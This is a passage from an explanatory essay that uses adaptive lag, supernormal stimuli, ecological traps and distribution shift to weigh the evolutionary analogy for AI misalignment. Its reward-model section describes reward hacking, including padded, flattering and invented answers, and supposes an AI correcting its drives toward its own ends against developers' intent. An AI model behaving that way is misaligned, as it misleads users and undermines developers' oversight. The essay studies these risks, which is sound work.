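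If present conditions last, selection might eventually cause birth rates to recover. People who want several children, or who start early, now contribute more than their share to the next generation, and these tendencies should spread to the extent that their children inherit them. At the rates measured so far, a recovery would take centuries, and conditions would probably change again in that time.

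### Falling behind a moving environment

The calculations so far treat the new environment as fixed while selection gradually adapts the population to it. Biologists who study climate change face a harder case, in which the environment keeps changing. Kopp and Matuszewski describe a model of this case that Michael Lynch and Russell Lande developed in the early 1990s.

In the model, a trait has an optimum, the value at which organisms leave the most offspring, and this optimum moves by an amount k in every generation. At first the population barely responds, because being slightly off the optimum costs little. As the gap widens, individuals nearer the optimum gain a greater advantage and selection becomes stronger. Eventually the average moves as fast as the optimum does, but at a constant distance behind it. This distance is the adaptive lag:

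lag = kV/G

G is the genetic variance of the trait. V describes how forgiving the environment is, and is large when organisms far from the optimum still reproduce fairly well. A lag reduces the population's growth rate by lag²/(2V), so doubling the speed of change quadruples the cost. If r is the growth rate of a population whose average sits at the optimum, the population can just replace itself when the cost equals r. This happens at the critical rate of environmental change:

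k_c = G√(2r/V)

Suppose G = 0.3 and V = 25, with the trait measured in standard deviations, and a well-adapted population would grow by about 65% per generation (r = 0.5). The critical rate is then 0.06 standard deviations per generation. If the optimum moves at half that rate, the population lags the optimum by 2.5 standard deviations and still grows. At the critical rate, it lags by 5 standard deviations and stops growing. At any higher rate, the population shrinks, which reduces its genetic variation and slows its adaptation further, and it usually goes extinct soon after.

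Kopp and Matuszewski conclude that populations can rarely sustain genetic change faster than 0.1 standard deviations per generation. More recently, Pagel, Gardner and Meade (2025) put the limit at 0.02 to 0.04 in *Quantitative-genetic analysis of directional adaptation suggests low maximum sustainable rates of change*. They simulated about 120,000 populations of a thousand individuals each, using heritabilities and other properties from studies of wild species, and varied how fast the optimal trait value moved. About 5% of the populations survived all 240,000 generations, and half had died out by generation 141. The median survival time was 47 generations when they counted a population as lost once half its members died in a single generation.

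A population can change much faster when people protect it. Laboratory breeders have changed the number of bristles on fruit flies by about 0.2 standard deviations per generation for 75 generations or more. In such experiments, breeders typically discard 80 to 95% of the animals in each generation and then restore the numbers. A wild population that lost that many would be unlikely to recover.

Organisms can also adjust within their own lifetimes. Great tits lay earlier in warm springs, when the caterpillars they feed their chicks appear sooner. In a model that Pagel and colleagues cite, these birds could survive warming of up to nearly 0.5°C a year with this flexibility and 0.028°C a year without it. The flexibility helps because their laying date changes with temperature in almost the same way as the best laying date does.

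Humans are far more flexible than great tits, and the model helps explain why they flourished in an environment so unlike the one that shaped their drives. A population can grow even while many of its members have fewer surviving children than they could have had, because its size depends on how many descendants people leave overall, whereas evolution depends on who leaves more than others. But unlike the tits' response to temperature, human flexibility does not reliably help people reproduce, since they have used it to postpone having children as well as to keep children alive.

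Contraception resembles a single large jump in the optimum more than a steady drift. After a jump, the population's average trait value moves toward the new optimum quickly at first, then more and more slowly. If the population shrinks while it adapts, its survival depends on its initial size and how far the optimum moved. Humanity is so numerous that, by this measure, selection could take many centuries to respond without any danger of extinction, even at today's birth rates.

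### Too slow for the pill, fast enough for milk

The claim that "evolution could not respond in time" is accurate for contraception, industrial food and most other changes of the past two centuries, because at 0.03 standard deviations per generation a trait shifts by only about a fifth of a standard deviation in that time. The claim is wrong about farming. Over ten thousand years, or nearly 350 generations, selection changed how people digest milk, resist disease and probably store fat. Buller argues that farming and industry must both have driven further psychological evolution. This is more plausible for farming than for industry, though the strongest individual signals in ancient DNA concern immunity rather than behaviour.

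The critics are right that natural selection barely corrected human drives during the changes that matter most to the comparison, and that AI developers can correct a system much faster, since they can retrain it within months. Yudkowsky agrees that selection was too slow, so the numbers are not evidence for either side on that point.

The slowness of natural selection only partly explains why human drives can fail to promote reproduction. Human ancestors had hundreds of thousands of years to adapt to foraging, yet they evolved a taste for sweetness rather than a wish to spread their genes. Another ten thousand years of selection in a world with contraception would probably work the same way, strengthening whatever heritable tendencies led to more births, such as a fondness for babies or a dislike of taking pills. People would have more children, but their drives would still be proxies for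 reproduction, and a later invention could separate the two again.

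## Supernormal stimuli and products designed around evolved drives

Companies look for products that people find hard to resist and keep making the ones that sell, so the inventions that separate a drive from its original benefit do not appear at random. Companies can find such products because many evolved responses keep growing as the stimulus gets stronger, well beyond the range in which the response was useful. Biologists first studied this property in birds.

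### Responses that overshoot

Herring gull eggs are about 7 centimetres long. Suppose one gull's urge to sit on an egg keeps rising with the egg's size, while another's rises in the same way up to 8 centimetres and then falls. Both birds respond the same way to any given real egg, so selection cannot favour one over the other. They differ only when someone puts a much larger egg in the nest. The maze where every door was red has the same ambiguity. Selection would have imposed a limit if oversized eggs had been common and gulls had lost chicks by sitting on them.

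The Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen coined the term supernormal stimulus for an artificial object that triggers an evolved response more strongly than the natural object does. *Supernormal Stimuli* (Barrett, 2010) describes Tinbergen's experiments with songbirds that lay pale blue eggs dappled with grey. The birds left their own eggs to sit on bright blue plaster ones with black polka dots, which were so large that the birds kept sliding off and climbing back on. Tinbergen's pupil Gerard Baerends later took about 200 fake eggs to a gull colony on the island of Terschelling. According to the University of Groningen's *Baerends' eggs*, he used giant, glass and square eggs, among others, to find out how a gull recognises an egg.

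The results of Tinbergen's most famous experiments, on herring gull chicks, were less tidy than textbooks suggest. Chicks peck at a red patch on the parent's yellow beak, and Tinbergen showed them model heads with patches of various colours. In his original data, other colours did better against red than he later reported. According to *Life in Newburgh on Ythan*, an online photo journal, he then ran another experiment presenting red and black equally often, found that chicks preferred red, and used the result to adjust the original figures. He explained the adjustment at first, but his books of 1951 and 1953 present the adjusted figures as if they were the raw data. The biologist Carel ten Cate, who traced the changes from paper to paper, remarks that "a lot of small steps make a big one". *Tinbergen revisited* (ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues, 2009) repeats and extends the experiments.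 The dispute over which colour chicks prefer does not affect the findings on oversized eggs.

Male jewel beetles in Western Australia made a similar mistake outside an experiment. Gwynne and Rentz (1983), in *Beetles on the Bottle*, reported that the males were trying to mate with discarded brown beer bottles. They suggested that the colour of the glass and the light reflected off its small bumps attracted the males. In a passage quoted by KUNC (2013), an American radio station, they describe setting out four bottles on open ground. Two attracted beetles within half an hour. Six males mounted the bottles, and none left until the researchers removed it. Rentz told Live Science (*Why Beetles Have Sex with Beer Bottles*) that ants dragged beetles off the bottles, and that pieces of many beetles lay around the more attractive bottles.

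In the same interview, Gwynne points out that only males seem to make such errors. Sperm takes little energy to produce, so a male that courts the wrong object usually loses little, and selection has done little to make males more careful. This explains why the beetles had no defence when a mistake became lethal. But a supernormal stimulus must attract males more strongly than real females do, and the test included no real females, so it shows only that bottles attract males.

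### Searching for the strongest trigger

Beer bottles attract beetles, though nobody designed them to. Someone who wanted to attract more beetles could make bottles in many sizes and shades of brown, count the beetles on each, and base the next batch on the bottle that attracted the most. After a few rounds, the bottles would probably attract far more beetles than the original did, even if their maker knew nothing about beetle vision.

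Companies can do much the same with people. A food manufacturer can vary the sugar, salt, fat and texture of a snack, have a panel taste the versions, and drop the ones that sell badly. A website operator can show two designs to different visitors and keep the one that holds their attention longer. In both cases, the company selects for a response it can measure, and evolved drives help determine that response.

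A random change in the environment is about as likely to weaken a drive's trigger as to strengthen it, but companies searching for products that sell keep only the changes that strengthen it. If the search is large, it finds products that chance alone would rarely produce. Suppose the appeal of possible snacks follows a normal distribution. The best of 10 random recipes will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations more appealing than the typical one, the best of 1,000 about 3.2, and the best of a million about 4.9. The search doesn't raise nutritional value to match unless buyers notice it and pay for it.

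Such a search could easily find recipes that mix fat and carbohydrate evenly. *Consuming an unprocessed diet reduces energy intake* (Brunstrom, Schatzker and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments in which people found foods such as croissants more rewarding than equally calorific foods that were mostly fat, such as cheese, or mostly carbohydrate, such as pretzels. One explanation is that fat and carbohydrate activate separate reward pathways, and that activating both together has a greater effect than the sum of their separate effects.

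### What the food trials measured

Ultra-processed foods, such as soft drinks, sweets and many ready meals, are industrial products made mostly from refined ingredients and additives. Some writers have suggested that manufacturers engineer them to be supernormal. Hall, Ayuketah and colleagues (2019) mentioned this idea in *Ultra-processed diets cause excess calorie intake and weight gain*. They stressed that no randomised trial had yet tested whether such food makes people gain weight, and then ran one.

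Ten men and ten women lived for 28 days in a research ward at the US National Institutes of Health. They ate an ultra-processed diet for two weeks and an unprocessed one for two weeks, in random order. The researchers offered them about twice as much food as they needed and told them to eat as much or as little as they wanted. The meals offered on the two diets contained similar amounts of calories, sugar, fat, salt and fibre.

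People ate 508 kilocalories a day more on the ultra-processed diet, roughly a fifth of the energy they used in a day. They gained 0.9 kilograms on it and lost 0.9 on the other diet. All the additional energy came from carbohydrate and fat, and protein intake hardly changed. Participants rated the two diets as equally pleasant, but they ate the ultra-processed meals faster, perhaps because the food was softer, and so may have swallowed more before they felt full. If this food is a supernormal stimulus, it increases how much people eat but not necessarily how much they enjoy it.

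Hall and colleagues did not design the trial to find out why people ate more on the ultra-processed diet. They dissolved fibre supplements in the drinks to match the two diets, which left the solid ultra-processed food with nearly twice as many calories per gram as the solid unprocessed food. The ultra-processed diet also contained slightly less protein, and people may have overeaten partly to get enough of it. Participants switched diets without a break and ate on a ward, where price and convenience did not affect their choices as they do in ordinary life. The difference in intake also narrowed slightly, to 459 kilocalories a day in the second week.

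Later trials have tried to separate the possible causes. In a follow-up by the same team, described in Hall (2024), people spend a week on each of four diets. Three are ultra-processed but differ in calories per gram and in how much of the food is "hyper-palatable", meaning rich in particular pairs of nutrients such as fat and sugar. Fortune (2025) reported that the first 18 participants ate about 1,000 kilocalories a day more on the ultra-processed diet high in both calories per gram and hyper-palatable food than on minimally processed food. Changing these qualities reduced intake even when the food was still ultra-processed. The result is preliminary, and Hall told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that his team was still analysing the data.

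Texture also affects how much people eat. In *Eating rate has sustained effects on energy intake from ultraprocessed diets* (2025), Forde, Heuven and colleagues gave 41 people in the Netherlands two diets that were both almost entirely ultra-processed. People ate 369 fewer kilocalories a day on the diet of foods that take longer to chew, although they liked the two diets equally and both had the same calories per gram.

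*Ultraprocessed or minimally processed diets following healthy dietary guidelines* (Dicken, Jassil and colleagues, 2025) reports a longer British trial that found a smaller effect. The researchers supplied 55 overweight adults with each kind of food for eight weeks, choosing products that met official dietary advice. Participants lost about 2% of their weight on minimally processed food and 1% on ultra-processed food. *Interpreting ultraprocessed food trial evidence* (Louie, 2026) points out that nobody withdrew during the ultra-processed periods, whereas 18% withdrew during the minimally processed periods, even though the meals were free and delivered. Louie counts this in favour of ultra-processed food, since a diet works only if people keep to it. The low dropout is also what one would expect of products that stayed on the market because customers kept choosing them.

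Ultra-processed food may not make people eat more once the diet ends. In *The Influence of Ultraprocessed Food Consumption on Energy Intake in Emerging Adulthood* (2025), 27 people aged 18 to 25 spent two weeks on an ultra-processed diet and two weeks on a comparison diet, with their calories fixed, and ate freely from a buffet after each. They ate no more after the ultra-processed diet than after the other, although those aged 18 to 21 did in an exploratory analysis.

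Researchers disagree about how to interpret this evidence. *Ultra-processed foods and cardiometabolic risk* concludes that the trials, though small and short, consistently show harmful short-term effects on intake and weight. Louie replies that none of the four trials he reviewed isolates processing as the cause, because the diets also differed in other ways. Ball (2026), in *What if we've got ultra-processed foods wrong?*, describes a re-analysis by European researchers who called the evidence against processing itself weak at best and emphasised softness and calories instead. By contrast, Dolan (2026), in *Even when calories and nutrients match*, reports a trial in which an ultra-processed meal raised insulin much more than a whole-food meal with nearly the same nutrients.

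Whether processing itself is to blame matters little for the comparison with AI. Soft, calorie-dense food with a rich mixture of nutrients leads many people to eat more than they need, and a company could discover each of these qualities by testing products and seeing which ones sell. The trials do not show how much of this food came from companies deliberately looking for ways to make people overeat. Soft texture and concentrated ingredients may also make food cheaper to produce and store.

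The trials also show that human appetite has limits. In Hall's data, Brunstrom and colleagues found that every participant ate more food by weight at the unprocessed meals, 57% more on average, while taking in fewer calories. More than half of that weight was fruit, vegetables and other food with few calories per gram. Brunstrom's team suggests that people give up some calories to get vitamins and minerals. *Time to revisit the passive overconsumption hypothesis?*, another analysis of the same trial, concludes that people respond to the calories in energy-rich meals instead of eating them without restraint. Human ancestors presumably met rich food often enough to evolve some defences against eating too much of it, whereas the songbirds had no such history with giant eggs.

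### Screens, companions and resistance

Writers have extended the idea of supernormal stimuli beyond food. In The Scientist, Barrett applies it to sweets, pornography and atomic bombs. These analogies don't measure harm. Pornography plausibly triggers sexual interest as plaster eggs triggered brooding, but most research on its effects relies on surveys, which cannot easily show whether heavy use makes people unhappy or unhappy people use it more.

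The evidence on social media is better but modest. In 2018, the economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid randomly chosen Facebook users to stay off the site for four weeks. Their well-being improved by about a tenth of a standard deviation, and they used Facebook less even after the payments ended. For AI companions, which are newer, a four-week study of about 1,000 people that MIT and OpenAI published in 2025 found that the heaviest users of a chatbot were lonelier at the end. But participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have been both a cause and a result of heavy use.

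The Facebook users show that people can correct such habits once they notice them. Advice alone does little, however. Dicken and colleagues report that fewer than 0.1% of British adults follow all the official dietary recommendations. Changing the product works better. After Britain announced a tax on sugary drinks, manufacturers cut the sugar in the affected drinks by more than 40%. Other rules limit access. Australia has barred children under 16 from holding accounts on major social media platforms since December 2025, and many families ban phones at dinner. Drugs can also weaken the drive itself. Semaglutide, which mimics a hormone that signals fullness, reduced body weight by about 15% in a large 2021 trial, compared with about 2% for a placebo.

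People adopted these remedies for reasons such as health and appearance, not to leave more descendants. A capable AI might likewise notice that one of its drives has led it astray and correct that drive, but the correction would serve its other drives, not necessarily what its developers intended.

### Reward models

Machine learning researchers have studied a close counterpart of the supernormal stimulus. Asking people to judge every answer a language model gives in training would be too slow, so developers collect a limited number of human comparisons between pairs of answers and train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer. They then train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model is like the evolved drive, because it learned what was good from a limited range of past cases, and the training procedure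 is like the food company, because it searches for whatever scores highest.

An answer's score reflects its real quality plus some error. The top-scoring answer out of ten is probably good, but out of a million, it may rank first because of an unusually large error. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists some common results, including padded answers, agreement with whatever the user believes, and invented reasoning.

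Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the effect at OpenAI in 2022. Real human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in their place and trained smaller proxy models on its preferences. They then searched for answers that the proxy scored highly and checked what the gold model made of them. In the simplest method, best-of-n, a language model writes n answers and the proxy picks one. The gold score followed the curve

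R = d(α − βd),

where d measures how far the search has moved the choice of answers away from the language model's usual ones. The constants α and β depend on the proxy. At first, the gold score rises almost in proportion to d. It peaks at d = α/2β and then falls, while the proxy's own score continues to rise. Reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself, produced a similar rise and fall along a slightly different curve.

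Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much search a given amount of human feedback can support. Let M be the number of comparisons and K the amount of search, which is the square of Gao's d. They proved that, in a simplified model, the best achievable gain in real quality grows roughly as

√min(log M, K).

Increasing the amount of search, K, helps only until K reaches about log M, where M is the number of comparisons. Beyond that, the comparisons contain too little information to distinguish excellent answers from answers that merely score well, and more search risks making the results worse. Doubling the useful amount of search requires roughly squaring the number of comparisons.

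To test this, they trained proxies on M comparisons from a gold model with 70 billion parameters, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000. They used each proxy to choose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, and recorded the highest gold score it reached at any amount of search. These peaks closely followed the square root of log M, which rises by only 40% over this 500-fold range. A plain logarithm fitted the smallest proxies about equally well, so the exact formula is less certain than the diminishing returns. As in the work of Gao and colleagues, the gold model stood in for human judgement.

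*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) reviews studies finding that larger reward models are harder to exploit, but that more capable agents are often better at exploiting a faulty reward, so the net effect of making both larger is unclear. Training a language model directly on human comparisons, without a separate reward model, does not help either, because it leads to a similar decline when developers optimize too far.

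### Searching before deployment

Critics of the evolutionary comparison can fairly reply that developers, unlike evolution, can deliberately create unusual test cases. Natural selection acts only on situations that occur, so it could not test how a gull would respond to a giant artificial egg. Developers can look for answers that the reward model wrongly scores highly, have people judge them, and add the judgements to its training data. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, advises checking a trained system against fresh human judgements and adversarial prompts, which are inputs that testers design to make it fail.

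Such a search might also avoid the steep data requirements that Aouad and colleagues found. Their proof assumes that developers choose which answers to compare without knowing anything about the answers' quality. Developers who focus on the reward model's likely mistakes should learn more from each comparison, but Aouad and colleagues leave that case to future work.

Developers can also stop training early. They commonly penalise a language model for moving too far from its original behaviour, which keeps it within the range where the reward model is fairly reliable. A food company has no such penalty and will keep improving a snack's appeal as long as sales rise. But an AI company that trains a chatbot to keep users talking, like the makers of Mink in Yudkowsky and Soares's story, has the same incentive as the food company, and its training optimises the chatbot to appeal to users' drives.

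Human judges are vulnerable in the same way. If people favour answers that flatter them or sound confident, optimising for high ratings will produce flattering, confident-sounding answers, and asking the same people for more ratings won't reveal the problem. A biologist can spot a polka-dotted plaster egg as a fake because the biologist doesn't share the songbird's attraction to it. Developers need judges or automated checks that don't share the weakness they are trying to find.

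The case that Yudkowsky and Soares worry about most, an AI with preferences of its own, is also the hardest to test. A reward model scores any answer, so developers can search for its mistakes directly. They have to infer a language model's preferences, if it has any, from its behaviour. They can watch what it does in many unusual situations, but without a score to guide the search, they may not find the equivalent of sucralose before the AI does.

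## How other species fare in environments new to them

People have altered the environments of almost all other organisms as well as their own, sometimes in only one respect that matters to a given animal. Biologists therefore have plenty of evidence on whether evolved creatures fare better when their surroundings change less drastically. Critics who treat the human case as an outlier assume that they do.

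### Evolutionary traps

James Snyder, who lives in southern Florida, once found that a Cuban tree frog had swallowed one of his Christmas lights, and he photographed the bulb glowing through its stomach. As Zimmer (2013) explains in *Freeing Animals From Our Evolutionary Traps*, the only lights its ancestors saw on trees were glowing insects, and a frog that snapped at them got a meal. (This frog survived and eventually spat the bulb out.)

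In an evolutionary trap, a sudden change in the environment breaks the link between a cue that an animal uses to make a decision and the outcome that used to follow (Schlaepfer, Runge and Sherman, 2002, *Ecological and evolutionary traps*). If the decision is about where to live, the trap is called an ecological trap. Traps are a narrower category than mismatches. A child becoming short-sighted indoors is an example of a mismatch but not a trap, because the eye's growth involves no decision. Traps are also closer than other mismatches to the worry that an AI system will competently pursue the wrong thing.

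Robertson and Hutto (2006), in *A Framework for Understanding Ecological Traps and an Evaluation of Existing Evidence*, distinguish ecological traps by how strongly they attract animals. Suppose birds choose where to nest by how green the leaves are, and foresters spray part of a wood to kill insects. The sprayed trees look as green as the others but hold less food, so birds settle equally in both parts, and the sprayed part is an equal-preference trap. If the spray also makes the leaves glisten, birds will prefer the sprayed part, which makes it a severe trap.

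Asphalt is a severe trap for mayflies. They find water by the horizontally polarised light it reflects, which vibrates mostly from side to side. György Kriska and colleagues showed in 1998 that some asphalt reflects this light so uniformly that mayflies find a road more attractive than a pond or stream. A female that lays her eggs there loses the whole clutch. Street lamps can strengthen the trap because they resemble the moon and their light becomes polarised when it reflects off the road, according to *The interface of ecological novelty and behavioral context* (Robertson, Campbell and colleagues, 2017).

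Sea turtles hatch at night and crawl towards the light of the open horizon, which on a dark beach leads them to the sea. Lights on buildings behind the beach can lead them inland instead, where they are unlikely to survive. As with the mayflies, a single addition to an otherwise familiar place is enough to misdirect them.

Bruce Robertson, Jennifer Rehage and Andrew Sih later reviewed 445 studies of traps. Zimmer reports that 86% of the severe ones combined danger with heightened attraction. In Robertson and Hutto's sense, a severe trap is by definition one that animals prefer, so this figure is not evidence that animals usually prefer what harms them. Introduced species were the leading cause of traps in the review, followed by farming and forestry. For example, a North American wasp that lays its eggs in a native ladybird now prefers an imported one, whose defences can kill the eggs. Conservationists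 have also set traps by accident. To help coho salmon breed, they attracted the fish to streams from which farmers later drew water, and the young salmon were stranded and died.

### When resemblance to the past helps

In *Evolution and behavioural responses to human-induced rapid environmental change*, Sih, Ferrari and Harris (2011) try to explain why some species cope with rapid environmental change caused by humans and others do not. An animal that encounters something new has to evaluate it and then respond, and it can go wrong at either step. They predict that the animal will respond to a new thing if that thing resembles something its ancestors responded to.

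This resemblance helps when the consequences are also similar. Prey that evolved alongside one predatory fish will probably avoid a similar introduced fish, whereas prey from waters without such fish often show little or no defence. But resemblance does harm when the consequences differ. Adders in Australia wait for the poison of toxic frogs to break down before eating them, but this does not work on the introduced cane toad, whose poison breaks down slowly. In Europe, water voles correctly fear the American mink and hide in their burrows, but female mink are small enough to follow them in.

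Sih and colleagues analyse such errors with detection theory, in which an animal responds whenever a cue seems stronger than some threshold. Suppose the cue strength that a prey animal perceives averages 0 for harmless animals and 2 for native predators, with a standard deviation of 1 for each kind of animal. If the prey hides whenever the strength exceeds 1, it will hide from 84% of native predators and 16% of harmless animals. It will hide only 31% of the time from an introduced predator whose cues average 0.5 with the same standard deviation. Lowering the threshold to 0 would raise this to 69%, but the prey would also hide from half of all harmless animals and lose feeding time.

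The same model applies to supernormal stimuli. If the cue a mayfly uses to find water averages 2 for ponds and 3 for asphalt roads, a mayfly with a threshold of 1 will respond to 84% of ponds and 98% of roads.

Biologists cannot easily work out such numbers in advance. Sih and colleagues borrow an image from Cameron Ghalambor and colleagues, who compare an animal's responses to a string that selection pulls tight across the range of past environments. Beyond that range, hardly anything holds the string in place. Gulls had never met a giant egg, so selection had hardly constrained how they would respond to one.

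### Animals that cope

Many species do well in human surroundings. Rats, mice and pigeons eat almost anything and live comfortably in buildings. Species from forest edges often adapt to suburbs, while those from old forests tend to stay away from towns. One species in a genus can be endangered while another is an invasive pest. Sih and colleagues report that invasive species are often more flexible than their relatives when they meet new foods, predators or competitors. Among birds and mammals, species with larger brains also tend to be more successful invaders. By these measures, humans should be among the animals best equipped for new environments, and their large population supports this.

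Learning can get an animal out of an evolutionary trap. Many animals need only one bad experience to learn to avoid a poisonous food. But *Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps* (2019) argues that traps are often hard to learn from. An animal that spawns only once cannot learn from spawning in the wrong place. A frog that leaves after laying her eggs never finds out that the pond dried up and killed her tadpoles.

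Some traps also reward the animal that falls into them. Gannets have learned to follow fishing boats for discarded fish, which are easy to get but unsuitable for their chicks. The birds are unlikely to learn to avoid food that seems rewarding. The paper cites the human appetite for sugar and fat as evidence that even the cleverest species do not always escape such traps. An animal learns to get more of what its drives reward, so when a drive no longer promotes reproduction, better learning can make the trap worse.

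Following other animals can be just as misleading. *Density dependent habitat selection in response to habitat loss* (2025) describes young reef fish that settle on dead coral because adults are already there, though they would otherwise rarely choose it.

Wild populations can also change over generations. In "The Pace of Modern Life, Revisited", Sarah Sanderson and colleagues analysed nearly 7,000 trait changes (McGill University, *Uncovering the underlying patterns in contemporary evolution*, 2022). They found a small but real difference in rates of change between natural populations and those disturbed by people. The highest rates nearly always came with intensive human disturbance, and pollution caused the fastest change. Tufted hair grass, for example, became 80% more tolerant of zinc in 26 years.

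These figures mix genetic change with adjustments individuals make during their lives. An earlier analysis by Andrew Hendry and colleagues, cited in *How fast is fisheries-induced evolution?*, found that traits changed 1.7 times as fast in human-affected environments as in natural ones, and attributed most of the change to individual adjustment.

Whether a population changes genetically or through individual adjustment matters for its survival. Pagel and colleagues examined 37 wild populations, nearly all of them birds, and found that 25 had shifted events such as egg-laying or migration earlier in the year. The median shift was 0.022 standard deviations a year, or roughly 0.04 to 0.09 per generation. If this change is genetic, many of these birds are evolving faster than the 0.02 to 0.04 standard deviations per generation that Pagel and colleagues consider sustainable. If the birds are mostly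 adjusting as individuals, as great tits do in warm springs, they may have more time.

### How often animals go wrong

Nobody knows what share of species respond badly to new environments, and we can't estimate it from the published cases of ecological traps. Biologists write about traps because they are striking, and are less likely to write about a bird that nests successfully beside a new road. Coverage is also uneven. Swearer, Morris and colleagues (2023), in *An overview of ecological traps in marine ecosystems*, note that marine scientists have paid traps little attention.

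Some of the published cases are also weak. Robertson and Hutto checked 45 papers presented or cited as evidence of ecological traps. To qualify, a study had to show that animals liked one habitat at least as much as another but survived or bred less well there. Only eight measured preference adequately. Many others inferred preference from crowding, but a habitat may be crowded with animals that stronger rivals have driven out of better ones.

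Five papers passed the whole test, and Robertson and Hutto rated the evidence in three of them as strong. One was the mayfly study. Another showed that dragonflies land on oil slicks and die there even when water is nearby. The third found that indigo buntings prefer to nest where there is a lot of forest edge, although they raise fewer young there. Many of the remaining studies had not set out to test for traps, so their failure to pass does not rule out a trap. Robertson and Hutto conclude that ecological traps are rare, hard to detect, or both.

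A different bias makes failure look rarer than it is. Some island species showed no fear of the first humans they met and are now extinct, so nobody can test what they preferred. Sih and colleagues also point out that all living organisms descend from ancestors that survived earlier upheavals. They should therefore be more resilient than a random sample of everything that has ever evolved.

The number of species in decline doesn't give us a failure rate, either. *Evolutionary dynamics in the Anthropocene* cites an estimate that human activity threatens as many as a million species with extinction. But habitat loss is probably the main cause of such declines, and a bird species whose forest is replaced by a shopping mall can die out without misjudging anything. The cases relevant to the comparison with AI are those in which an animal functions well but seeks the wrong thing. Robertson calls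 such behaviour "perfectly miscalibrated" in Cottier's article for Discover Magazine.

Evidence from animals shows that a drive can misfire without a radical change in the environment, so critics cannot dismiss the human case merely because modern life is so new. But many species cope with new environments, so the human case cannot establish that failure is the normal result. The animal evidence is not enough to estimate how likely a drive is to misfire in a new environment.

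### What is unusual about humans

Human drives have changed little while the population has grown, and in other species too, traits usually change more slowly than population size. DeLong, Forbes and colleagues (2016), in *How fast is fast?*, compared rates of change across a wide range of species and found that traits changed on average about a quarter as fast as population size. The gap is probably far larger in humans, whose population has grown eightfold since 1800, than in most species.

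Humans are much more unusual in having made most of their new environment themselves. Roads attract mayflies by accident, because of how asphalt reflects light, but people built supermarkets and developed contraceptives because they wanted what these provide. People began reshaping their surroundings long before industry, and *Evolving human niche* comments favorably on archaeological evidence that they were transforming the living world early on. Critics can therefore fairly call humans an outlier, but mainly because of where the novelty came from.

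Humans are also unusual in having fewer children than their ancestors did, despite plenty of food and good medicine. Rats that move into a city with plenty of food and few predators generally raise more young. A mayfly population that laid most of its eggs on roads would soon disappear, but humanity can withstand low birth rates for a long time because the inventions that kept children alive have made it so numerous.

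## Kinds of distribution shift and where the human case fits

Sugar has become far more common, sucralose is a new substance, and contraception lets people have sex without having babies. Machine learning researchers would classify these as different kinds of distribution shift. A developer can correct for some kinds with existing data, but others require new data or a learner that uses different features.

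### Five kinds of shift

Suppose a system receives an input x, such as an email, and should produce the correct output y, such as "scam" or "honest". Its training data are draws from a probability distribution p(x, y), which is the product of two factors:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x)

The joint distribution p(x, y) is the product of p(x), which is how often each input occurs, and p(y | x), which is the probability that y is correct when the input is x. In a distribution shift, p(x, y) differs between training and deployment.

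In covariate shift, p(x) changes but p(y | x) stays the same. For example, users of a language model gradually change what they ask about and how they phrase it, but a good answer to a given prompt remains good. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) examines this kind of drift in 192 settings built from real prompts.

In label shift, p(y) changes but p(x | y) does not. If scams become three times as common but their wording stays the same, a language model that sorts email should assign a higher probability of being a scam to the same ambiguous message. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) lists label shift alongside covariate and concept shift as a problem for large models.

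In concept shift, p(y | x) changes, so the correct output for the same input changes. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) gives the example of a negative word that becomes slang for something good, which would lead a language model to mistake praise for complaint. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes the extreme case, in which every answer to a yes-or-no task flips. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) calls concept shift the hardest kind, because no learner can be robust to arbitrary changes in which answers are correct.

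The support of a distribution is the set of situations that can occur under it. Loss of support means that deployment includes inputs for which p_train(x) is zero, as when a user asks a language model for code in a programming language invented after its training. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that the usual measure of concept shift is then not well defined. Training provides no correct answer for such an input, so there is nothing to compare the correct answer in deployment with.

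In self-induced shift, the system's actions, or people's use of it, change the inputs it receives. A coding agent that works on one program for weeks will end up reading mostly code it wrote.

These categories overlap. Self-induced shift is defined by its cause, so it can also be any of the others. Label shift normally changes p(y | x) too, because the same ambiguous email is more likely to be a scam when scams are common.

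### Reweighting old data

If deployment differs from training only in how often things occur, a developer can correct for this without collecting new examples. The method is importance weighting, which multiplies the error on each training example by

w(x) = p_deploy(x) / p_train(x)

If legal questions make up 1% of the training data but 20% of deployment, each legal question in the training data gets a weight w(x) of 20. The weighted training error then equals the expected deployment error, because p_train(x) × w(x) = p_deploy(x).

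Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems*, apply importance weights to pairs of inputs and outputs. They prove that the weighted training error equals the deployment error whenever the training support covers everything that occurs in deployment. Where p_train is zero, the formula divides by zero, and there is no training example to weight. The weighted error leaves those cases out, so it is always lower than the deployment error.

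Fang and colleagues illustrate this with red and blue points on a square divided into four smaller squares. A classifier trains on many points from the two left squares, then has to classify points from all four. In one version, importance weighting works well because the boundary learned on the left also happens to be correct on the right. In another, it fails completely. Their own method adds labelled examples from the new region directly to the training data, and it works in both versions with just one labelled point per square. A small amount of new data can therefore help a lot, but someone has to collect it from the region that training missed.

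### Sweetness in numbers

Suppose that 99% of the sweet foods in the ancestral environment were nourishing and 1% were not, while today 30% are and 70% are not. These figures are invented, but they make the calculation easy to follow. The weights are

nourishing: 0.30 / 0.99 ≈ 0.3

empty: 0.70 / 0.01 = 70

A learner that tried 1,000 sweet foods in the past would have met about 990 nourishing ones and 10 empty ones. After weighting, these count as 300 and 700, which matches the present. But the ten empty foods now carry 70% of the weight, so anything unusual about them distorts the result. The effective sample size, by a standard formula that divides the square of the summed weights by the sum of the squared weights, is only about 20.

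If empty sweetness never occurred in the past, the second weight is 0.70 / 0, which is undefined, so reweighting cannot help. A small sample can cause the same problem. If 1% of sweet foods were empty, a learner that tried 50 sweet foods would have a 60% chance of finding no empty ones.

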